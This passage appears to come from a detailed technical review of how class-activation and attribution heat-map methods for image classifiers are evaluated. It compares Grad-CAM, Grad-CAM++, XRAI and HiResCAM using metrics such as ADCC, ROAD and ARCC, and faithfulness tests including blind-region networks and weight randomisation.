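Poppi and colleagues find that Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ each do better on three networks. In Cai's test, Grad-CAM does better on every convolutional network except VGG-16, including three that the table leaves out. Each method does better on two of the four Swin Transformers, a newer type of network, in the same test. Grad-CAM++ does better on VGG-16 in both studies, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues also used VGG-16 for their main experiments.

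Neither of the parts that ADCC adds, coherency and complexity, measures faithfulness. Fake-CAM has a coherency of 100% because it always produces the same map. The complexity penalty lowers the score of a faithful map for any network that uses most of the image, such as the one that identified hospitals from X-rays.

### A half-bright map that fools ADCC

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduces HalfCAM, a simple map that gets around the complexity penalty. It is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Like Fake-CAM, it does not depend on the classifier.

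HalfCAM has a complexity of about 0.5 and a coherency of 1, since its map never changes. The network receives the whole image at half strength and can often still recognise it. If the network's confidence doesn't fall at all, the ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 75%. If it falls by 10%, the ADCC is 73%. Grad-CAM++ scored between 73% and 77% in the test by Poppi and colleagues, so a map without any information could match it.

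Domeniconi and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 ImageNet images with four networks. HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods. They recommend two other scores, ROAD and ARCC, on which HalfCAM, a map of ones and a map of random values all did poorly.

ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, is an existing score that removes pixels in two opposite orders. One run removes the pixels with the least heat, and the other removes those with the most. With $f_{\text{least}}(k)$ and $f_{\text{most}}(k)$ for the network's confidence after removing a share $k$ of the pixels,

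$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k}\big(f_{\text{least}}(k)-f_{\text{most}}(k)\big), \qquad k = 0.2,\;0.4,\;0.6,\;0.8.$$

Suppose the confidence is 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 after removing the least relevant pixels, and 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 after removing the most relevant ones. The differences are 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, and ROAD is their average, 0.6. With HalfCAM, almost all pixels are tied. Removing the pixels ranked most relevant lowers the confidence about as much as removing those ranked least relevant, so ROAD is close to zero.

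ROAD reduces the artificial edges by filling in the removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings instead of black. Both runs also remove the same share of the image, so a method can't raise its score by producing broad or bright maps.

ARCC is the new composite score that Domeniconi and colleagues propose. It has the same formula as ADCC, except that ROAD takes the place of one minus Average Drop. (ROAD can be negative for a map that ranks the pixels badly, and a harmonic mean then stops making sense, so a program needs a rule for this case.)

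Unlike ROAD, ARCC also depends on how bright the map is. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which makes faint areas much brighter but keeps the order of the pixels. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. They see this as an advantage of ARCC, and it is if the concern is that the altered map would mislead a viewer, but both maps rank the pixels' importance in the same order.

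### Checking the scores against known answers

To find out which scores can be trusted, Domeniconi and colleagues made a dataset for which they could assume the right heat map. Each image shows a filled or empty circle, square or triangle on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shapes vary at random in colour, size, position and rotation. All six classes have the same mix of backgrounds, so a network can't use the background to tell them apart. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on test images with new backgrounds, so they must have used the shapes.

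They then ran ten heat map methods on four networks and used cosine similarity to measure how closely each heat map matched the shape's pixels. A good score should rise and fall with this similarity, so they computed the correlation between the score and the similarity. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, an existing set of artificial birds, where the reference score comes from removing parts of the bird and observing how the network responds.

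Average Drop had the lowest correlation of all the scores on both datasets. ARCC had the highest on the shapes dataset, and ARCC and ROAD were about equal on FunnyBirds.

The result for Average Drop agrees with the evidence from Fake-CAM. However, the formula that Domeniconi and colleagues print divides by the confidence in the explanation map, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 would count as 100% instead of 50%. This may be just a misprint, but if they also computed the score this way, a few images with very large drops could have weakened the correlation.

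ARCC's lead over ROAD on the shapes is weaker evidence. The shapes are often small, so compact maps get a higher cosine similarity, and ARCC's complexity term also rewards compact maps. This term would put ARCC at a disadvantage on a dataset where the network needed most of the image. The known answers are also approximate. If a network recognised a triangle from one corner, as it might, a faithful map would mark only that corner and get a low similarity.

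Domeniconi and colleagues did not test plain Grad-CAM, so their results don't settle whether Grad-CAM++ is more faithful than Grad-CAM. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Grad-CAM++ had an average ARCC of 0.22 with VGG11, 0.37 with ResNet18, 0.15 with Swin-Tiny and 0.47 with ConvNeXt-Tiny. Integrated gradients, which XRAI starts from, averaged 0.44, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.18 on the same networks. The standard deviations across images were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3.

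The Grad-CAM++ figures come from the shallowest layer considered in each network, where maps are noisier than at the last convolutional layer, the usual choice. Multiplying the shallow map by the maps from all deeper layers raised ARCC in three of the four networks, for example from 0.37 to 0.51 with ResNet18. The low scores are therefore at least partly due to the choice of layer.

### Performance information curves

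Kapishnikov and colleagues tested XRAI with a different kind of score. They start from a blurred image instead of a black one, because a sharp boundary between hidden and visible parts can itself change a network's output. The procedure has five steps:

1. Blur the whole image.
2. Restore the original pixels in the area that the heat map ranks highest. The result resembles a photograph with one part in focus.
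3. Run the classifier on this picture.
4. Compress the picture and divide its file size by that of the compressed original. This ratio is the information level.
5. Repeat with larger areas and for all images, and group the results by information level.

A performance information curve plots the classifier's performance against the information level, and it has two versions. The accuracy information curve shows the share of images that the classifier gets right. The softmax information curve shows the median, over the images, of the classifier's confidence in the restored image divided by its confidence in the original. The score is the area under the curve, so a method does well if it restores the classifier's performance while adding little information.

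The file size approximates how much information the picture contains. The restored area would be a simpler measure, but Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that using it would heavily penalise methods that produce connected regions. A grainy map can scatter a few pixels over a whole cat, while a connected region with as many pixels covers only a patch of its fur. The scattered pixels may sketch the cat well enough to make it easier to recognise than the patch of fur would. The grainy map loses this advantage when file size is the measure, because a picture that keeps switching between sharp and blurred pixels compresses badly.

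*XRAI: Better Attributions Through Regions* defends its choice of axis partly because people find cluttered displays harder to understand. That is a good reason to prefer connected regions in a display, but a grainy map could still be more faithful to the classifier. The choice of axis therefore makes it hard to compare XRAI with pixel methods such as integrated gradients. Comparing XRAI with Grad-CAM is fairer because both produce connected regions.

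| Method | ResNet-50: softmax curve | ResNet-50: accuracy curve | Inception: softmax curve | Inception: accuracy curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
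| Plain gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random values | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

XRAI and Grad-CAM are best read as tied, because their scores are close and come without any measure of uncertainty. XRAI's largest lead is 0.017, on the softmax curve for Inception. Grad-CAM leads by 0.011 on the softmax curve for ResNet-50, and the two methods score almost the same on the two accuracy curves. Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless write that XRAI outperforms all other methods, with Grad-CAM close behind.

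XRAI has a large lead over Grad-CAM in object overlap but almost no lead on this score. If both scores are right, XRAI's sharper outlines match the outlines people draw but give the classifier little information beyond what Grad-CAM's rounder regions provide.

Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the methods rank in a similar order on the curves and on localisation tests, so they suggest that the curves can replace localisation tests when a dataset has no outlines. They also cite this agreement, along with the look of the maps, as evidence that the curves work. But the agreement is weak evidence that the curves measure faithfulness. If a network relied on a marker in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful map should score well on the curve but overlap poorly with the outlined area.

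The edge detector is a useful control because it does not use the classifier. It scored 0.552 on the accuracy curve for ResNet-50, higher than the plain gradient and not far below integrated gradients with two baselines, which scored 0.579. A method can evidently get much of its score by highlighting detailed parts of the photograph. XRAI's segments follow such edges, so the lack of a control with random attributions over the same segments matters here too.

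The table also shows that, with ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored clearly better with four random baselines than with the black and white pair that XRAI uses. With Inception, the two versions scored about the same. The pair takes half the computation, but Kapishnikov and colleagues did not test XRAI with random baselines, which might have raised its score on ResNet-50.

### What restored regions cannot reveal

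Kapishnikov and colleagues want the curves to reward a correct ranking of the whole image, not just its most important part. In their example, a husky stands in front of snow. The husky may be enough for a correct prediction, but a developer would also want to know that the network uses the snow.

If the husky alone brings the classifier back to full accuracy, restoring the snow next can't raise it further. A map that ranks the snow second would then score no better on the curves than one that ranks it last, unless the order changes the file size.

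Tests that remove regions can fail in the opposite way. If the husky and the snow are each enough for the prediction, removing only one of them doesn't change it, so both look irrelevant. The output of the network that identified hospitals from X-rays could stay almost the same whichever grid cell a test removed. ROAD partly avoids this problem by removing up to 80% of the image, but it still can't show whether the network used one of the regions or both.

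### Later versions of the curves

Later papers have kept the basic design of the curves but changed the details. *IDGI* (2023), which proposes a way to remove noise from integrated gradients, uses both curves to compare methods on 11 networks. It blurs with a radius of 20 pixels and divides the information level into 100 bins. A weaker blur leaves more of the object recognisable at the start, which should raise the scores of all methods, so areas under the curve from different papers are not directly comparable.

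Other papers measure information differently. *Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients* (2022) directly calculates the entropy of the image's grey values instead of using the compressed file size. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) allows either file size or second-order entropy, and plots the uncertainty of the network's prediction instead of its accuracy. This version needs no labels, so it can also test heat maps on images whose correct class is unknown.

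The measure of information can affect which method scores highest. If entropy depends only on how often each grey value occurs, a picture whose left half is black and right half is white has 1 bit per pixel, and so does a picture with the same pixels scattered at random. But the first compresses to almost nothing, while the second hardly compresses at all. With this simple kind of entropy, graininess would no longer lower a map's score, and integrated gradients could score closer to XRAI and Grad-CAM without any change in the heat maps.

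## Tests in which the evidence available to the model is known

In masking and blurring tests, researchers must infer what a network used from how its output changes when the image is altered. A stricter test uses a network built so that part of the image cannot affect its output, which makes any heat on that part an error.

These tests detect only heat that falls outside the part of the image available to the model. A map that marks one arbitrary pixel inside that part would pass. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) acknowledge that their own test cannot check whether heat inside the available part is in the right place.

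### Averaged gradients and unused positions

In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Rachel Draelos and Lawrence Carin explain how Grad-CAM can highlight areas the model did not use. They consider networks that pass their last feature maps straight to one fully connected layer. This layer has a separate weight for every position of every feature map, so a pattern may affect the output at the top of the image but not at the bottom. The gradient at each position equals that position's weight.

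Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position and then sums over the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

In these networks, the values of $H^c$ add up to the class score minus the bias, so a position gets positive heat only if it raised the score. Grad-CAM first averages the gradients over the whole feature map, which erases the difference between used and unused positions.

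To illustrate the problem, suppose a network has a single feature map with two positions, and the activation is 2 on the left and 6 on the right. The final layer gives the left position a weight of 1 and the right a weight of 0, so the class score is 2 and the right side contributes nothing to it.

| | Left (used) | Right (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 2 | 0 |
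| Grad-CAM, channel weight 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM++, channel weight 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

For Grad-CAM++, the total activation is 8, so $G$ is 8 on the left, alpha is 1/10, and the channel weight is 0.1. Both methods give the unused position three times as much heat as the used one. Grad-CAM++ has the same fault because it also keeps only one weight per channel.

Grad-CAM can sometimes avoid this error because it keeps negative gradients, which Grad-CAM++ discards. If the model has a second feature map with activations of 0 on the left and 6 on the right, and final-layer weights of −1 and 0, the class score is still 2 because the second map is inactive on the left. Grad-CAM gives this map a channel weight of −0.5, which subtracts 3 from the right position and leaves the correct map of 1 and 0. The Grad-CAM++ map stays at 0.2 and 0.6. Grad-CAM is right here only by luck, since a negative channel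 weight could equally lower the value at the position the network used.

The guarantee for HiResCAM holds only for the last convolutional layer of a network, and only when a single fully connected layer follows it. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so the guarantee does not cover it. In networks that end in average pooling and a linear layer, such as ResNets, averaging the gradients loses no information, and Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM.

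A ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 were trained on PASCAL VOC 2012 with their pooling removed, so that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would produce different maps. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 classes. HiResCAM's error was zero by definition, because its map was the reference.

Draelos and Carin's localisation results are more informative. With the best threshold for each method and class, average overlap with the objects in the ResNet was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. In the DenseNet, the scores were 29.4% and 28.9%. They also showed online workers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger and more focused on the object. For dogs, 53% of answers favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 26% HiResCAM.

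The less faithful method thus located objects slightly better on the same classifiers. A pattern the network used at one position often occurs elsewhere on the same object, so spreading heat to every position with that pattern can fill in the object. It can also put heat in the wrong place. In chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

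### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested for this fault in a trained network. They took a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14×14 positions, permanently set to zero every weight connecting the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer, and then trained the network on ImageNet. It was still a usable classifier, with a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, against 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

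Nine of 14 rows correspond to 64% of the image, but the area that cannot influence the output is smaller, because filters overlap and pixels below the boundary still affect the rows above it. Tracing the connections back to the image shows that this area is the bottom 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. They made one set by joining parts of two ImageNet photographs, and the other by using an image generator to draw one animal stacked on top of another. To score a map, they square its heat values, divide the sum over the blind strip by the sum over the whole map, and take the square root. The table gives this score as a percentage, where zero is correct.

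| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |

Each score is the square root of the strip's share of the squared heat, expressed as a percentage, so 28.8 means that 8.3% of the squared heat lies in the strip, and 22.7 means 5.2%. A map with equal heat everywhere would score 49.1, because the strip covers 24.1% of the image. Both methods put most of their heat in the area the network had access to, but both also mark an animal outside it.

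Grad-CAM++ does worse than Grad-CAM on both sets, by 6.1 and 6.9 points. If the ± values are standard deviations over the images, these gaps are too large to be chance variation between images, although the test covers only one network. Grad-CAM++ probably does worse because its maps are broader. A broader map can help in localisation tests, but here all the extra heat in the strip is wrong.

HiResCAM's perfect score needs careful reading because the test doesn't penalise a map for omitting areas that could affect the output. HiResCAM's enlarged map is zero over the bottom 61% of the image, although the network cannot use only the bottom 24%. The area in between could affect the output through the overlapping filters.

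### The proof for Grad-CAM

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that a simpler network should show the same fault before training. It has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, then max pooling, then a linear layer. Its weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, except the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the image, which are zero.

Grad-CAM's channel weight is proportional to the sum of that channel's linear weights. It is therefore also a normal random number with mean zero, and it doesn't depend on the feature maps. At any position, the weighted sum of the activations is then normal with mean zero too. The final ReLU removes the negative half of this distribution, so the average that remains is positive. With $Z$ positions in each feature map and $P$ positions after pooling, the expected heat is

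$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] = \frac{\tau}{2Z}\sqrt{\frac{P}{\pi}}\;\;\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\sum_k \big(A^k_{ij}\big)^2}.$$

The formula contains only the activations at the position, so it makes no difference whether the position lies in the visible half or the blind half. For networks with more than 20 filters, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a lower bound that grows with the brightness of the image patch, so Grad-CAM is expected to mark any part of the picture that isn't black.

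The result concerns an average over random networks. In any one of them, the sum at a given position is as likely to be negative as positive, and the map shows no heat where the sum is negative. Training could also, in principle, remove the fault, so it matters that the experiment with the VGG network tested a trained model.

The paper has no corresponding proof for Grad-CAM++, but the algorithm suggests a stronger result. A channel gets a positive weight if any of its gradients is positive, which is almost certain when it has dozens of random linear weights, and no channel gets a negative weight. Nearly every position where some filter responds must then receive heat, including in the blind half, and this would happen in more than about half of the random networks.

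### Grids with disconnected classifiers

Rao and colleagues worked with grids of four photographs. In an existing test, the Grid Pointing Game, each photograph shows a different class, and a method should place its heat for a class on the photograph of that class. The score is the share of positive heat that falls on that photograph, so a uniform map scores 0.25. This test cannot prove a map wrong, because the whole grid affects every class score. If two photographs show different breeds of dog, the second dog may actually raise the score for the first breed.

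Rao and colleagues therefore cut the connections. In their version, DiFull, the convolutional layers process each photograph separately, and each photograph has its own copy of the final classifier, which receives no information from the other three. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. A method that marks features of the class regardless of whether the classifier received them will mark both photographs, and if it marks them equally, it scores 0.5 instead of 1.

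Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method with VGG11 and ResNet18. At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and the other methods with one weight per channel all did worse on DiFull than on the Grid Pointing Game, because they marked both photographs of the repeated class. LayerCAM, which keeps a separate weight for each position, did not have this problem. Rao and colleagues show the scores only as box plots, so the size of any gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ is hard to state.

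The ResNet18 result shows that average pooling does not always prevent the fault. In DiFull, each classifier pools only over its own photograph, so the gradient is constant there and zero on the other three. But Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the entire grid and applies the resulting weight everywhere, including the corner with the second dog.

Such a network is not used in practice, so Rao and colleagues also tested a milder version, in which the convolutional layers process the grid as one image and only the final classifiers are separate. The results were very similar. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) repeats the tests with the larger networks VGG19 and ResNet-152 and finds the same weakness in methods that use one weight per channel.

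The arithmetic with the cat and the dog suggested that Grad-CAM++ separates classes less well than Grad-CAM, and results from the ordinary Grid Pointing Game also fit this prediction. Rao and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods that localise well at the last layer of VGG11. They describe the other class activation methods, including Grad-CAM++, as localising poorly for around half the images, though this description covers the group as a whole.

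### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, whereas integrated gradients explains the whole network, starting from the pixels. Rao and colleagues argue that this makes Grad-CAM's task much easier, so they applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last layer.

Much of the difference between the methods disappeared when they were applied at the same layer. On the Grid Pointing Game, integrated gradients at the pixel level placed positive attributions outside the correct photograph nearly as often as inside it, but at the last layer it did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ and similar methods performed poorly at the input, where they highlighted edges in all four photographs and their median score fell below 0.25.

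Blurring also helped integrated gradients. Rao and colleagues smoothed its pixel maps for images of 448×448 pixels. With a kernel 257 pixels wide, it localised better in VGG11 than Grad-CAM at the last layer. After smoothing, the two methods also tended to succeed and fail on the same images. With a 129-pixel kernel, the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80 in VGG11 and from 0.18 to 0.63 in ResNet18.

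Like the earlier localisation test with blurred integrated gradients, this suggests that some of XRAI's advantage over the pixel map comes from smoothing alone. That would also help explain why XRAI and Grad-CAM tied on the performance information curves.

Neither the blind-network study nor the grid studies tested XRAI, but integrated gradients, the method XRAI starts from, should do well in such tests. It satisfies the Dummy axiom, so it gives exactly zero to a pixel that cannot affect the output, and it was almost perfect on DiFull.

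XRAI's averaging over segments could undo some of this. Suppose a segment has 1,000 pixels in the visible part of the image, with an average attribution of 0.6, and 1,000 in the blind strip, with zero attribution. XRAI gives all 2,000 pixels a value of 0.3, so half of the highlighted area could not have affected the model's output. In the joined photographs, most segments would end at the seam, and the 5-pixel enlargement of each segment would spread heat into only about a tenth of the strip. In the generated images, one animal's fur may continue into the next, so more segments would cross the boundary.

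The display can cause a further error. If segment values range from −0.4 to 0.6 and a program rescales them to range from 0 to 1, an unused segment with a value of zero appears at 40% of full brightness. Ranking the segments by value also places unused segments above those that counted against the class.

### Randomising the network

Another kind of test removes what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaces the trained weights with random ones and checks whether the heat map changes. It randomizes the whole network, progressively more layers, or a single layer while the others keep their trained weights. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. A related test trains the network on randomly assigned labels.

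Grad-CAM passed these checks, while guided backpropagation, a method that changes how gradients pass through ReLUs, still produced convincing maps for networks with random weights. Passing is only weak evidence that a method is faithful, because Grad-CAM also highlights animals that cannot affect a network's output.

Grad-CAM++ might do worse on this test. Suppose a network ends in average pooling, and a dog activates three channels equally, with a value of 4 each. Randomising the last layer might change the weights for "dog" from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, −2 and 0.5. Grad-CAM's sum at the dog then falls from 12 to −2 (leaving out the division by $Z$), so the dog disappears from the map. Grad-CAM++ drops the negative channel, so its sum at the dog stays positive, and after rescaling its map looks the same as before. This prediction applies only when the last layer alone is randomised, because randomising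 earlier layers would also change the feature maps. Cai's maps for an orchid, in which Grad-CAM++ still marked the cat and the dog, are consistent with this prediction.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions how much the randomisation tests prove, finding that their outcome depends on the images. If a picture has one object on a plain background, that object is all a random network can respond to, so its map may resemble the trained network's map even when the method is sound.

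The study therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. It trained one network to name a shape and another to name a digit, and compared their maps with those of a random network. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient. The study concludes that this kind of test gives no reason to prefer either of these two methods over the other.

### Whether XRAI's segments could hide a failure

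Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that XRAI must depend on the model if integrated gradients does, because XRAI uses the attributions that integrated gradients produces. Their evidence covers only integrated gradients and includes no XRAI maps. They cite an analysis in which integrated gradients' attributions for random and trained networks were uncorrelated. They also show examples on handwritten digits, computed with black and white baselines, in which the attributions fell on the strokes for a network that had learned correct labels and were scattered for one that had learned random labels.

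Other evidence supports their premise. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), randomizing the last layer of an Inception network brought the rank correlation between its original and new integrated gradients maps close to zero, and the correlation stayed there as more layers were randomized.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, because averaging can discard the part that changed. Take an image with two segments of four pixels each.

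| | Segment A | Average | Segment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 5, −1, 5, −1 | 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |
| Random network | −1, 3, −1, 3 | 1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0 |

The two pixel maps are strongly negatively correlated (−0.74). The XRAI maps are identical after rescaling, with segment A at full brightness and segment B dark. With only two segments, a random ranking would agree with the trained one half the time. A real image has hundreds of segments, so full agreement by chance is unlikely, but the segment outlines are the same whatever the network has learned.

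Arun and colleagues tested XRAI on their two sets of chest X-rays. They replaced the weights of an InceptionV3 network with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and measured each new map's structural similarity to the original. A method passed if this similarity fell below the average similarity between the trained network's maps of different X-rays, because randomising the network should change a map at least as much as switching to another patient does.

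XRAI failed on both sets, even when every layer was random, while Grad-CAM passed on both. Only two of the eight methods failed on the pneumonia set. Arun and colleagues take XRAI's result to mean that its maps do not depend on what the model learned.

That conclusion is too strong. XRAI's maps from trained networks located both diseases better than its maps from random ones, which could not have happened if the weights made no difference. The pass mark also puts XRAI at a disadvantage, because the shared segments that helped it in the repeatability test could keep the similarity high here even if their ranking had changed completely.

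The test therefore doesn't show that XRAI ignores the model. But an XRAI map of an untrained network can look much like one of a trained network, with the same clean regions, so a user can't tell from its appearance that something is wrong. A better test would compare the order of the segments before and after randomisation, to show whether the ranking, apart from the outlines, depends on the trained weights.

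### Planted features

Tests with blind networks and random weights can reveal false heat or insensitivity, but they cannot show whether a method finds the evidence that a network used. To test this, researchers can plant a feature that alone determines the label, as in the pictures with several objects or the coloured shapes of Domeniconi and colleagues.

XRAI's result would probably depend on how easy the planted feature is to segment. On an X-ray, for example, a letter R is easier to segment than a faint shadow. If the feature is a bright sticker of 10×10 pixels with its own segment, XRAI enlarges that segment to about 20×20 pixels, so the sticker fills a quarter of the marked area. A Grad-CAM++ cell in a 7×7 grid covers 32×32 pixels, and the sticker would fill at most a tenth of it. If the feature were a faint tint, Grad-CAM++ could have the advantage instead. A benchmark that used only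 stickers would therefore overstate how well XRAI finds shortcuts in general.

Scoring also needs care because XRAI gives every pixel in a region the same value. A common version of the pointing game counts a hit if any of the hottest pixels lies on the target. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that this rule favours LIME and KernelSHAP, which also assign one value to a whole region. Drawing a single pixel at random from the hottest ones removed most of their advantage. In the sticker example, XRAI would always score a hit under the usual rule, but a randomly drawn pixel would land on the sticker only 25% of the time.

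The same study averaged all maps over squares of 16×16 pixels to compare them at equal resolution. At that resolution, Grad-CAM++ was the best of the existing methods on VGG-16, while Grad-CAM was among the leaders on ResNet-50. The targets here were outlined objects in ImageNet photographs, but the networks could use anything else in the picture. This is further evidence that the ranking of the two methods depends on the network, but because the test measured localisation, it doesn't show which method finds a planted shortcut more reliably.
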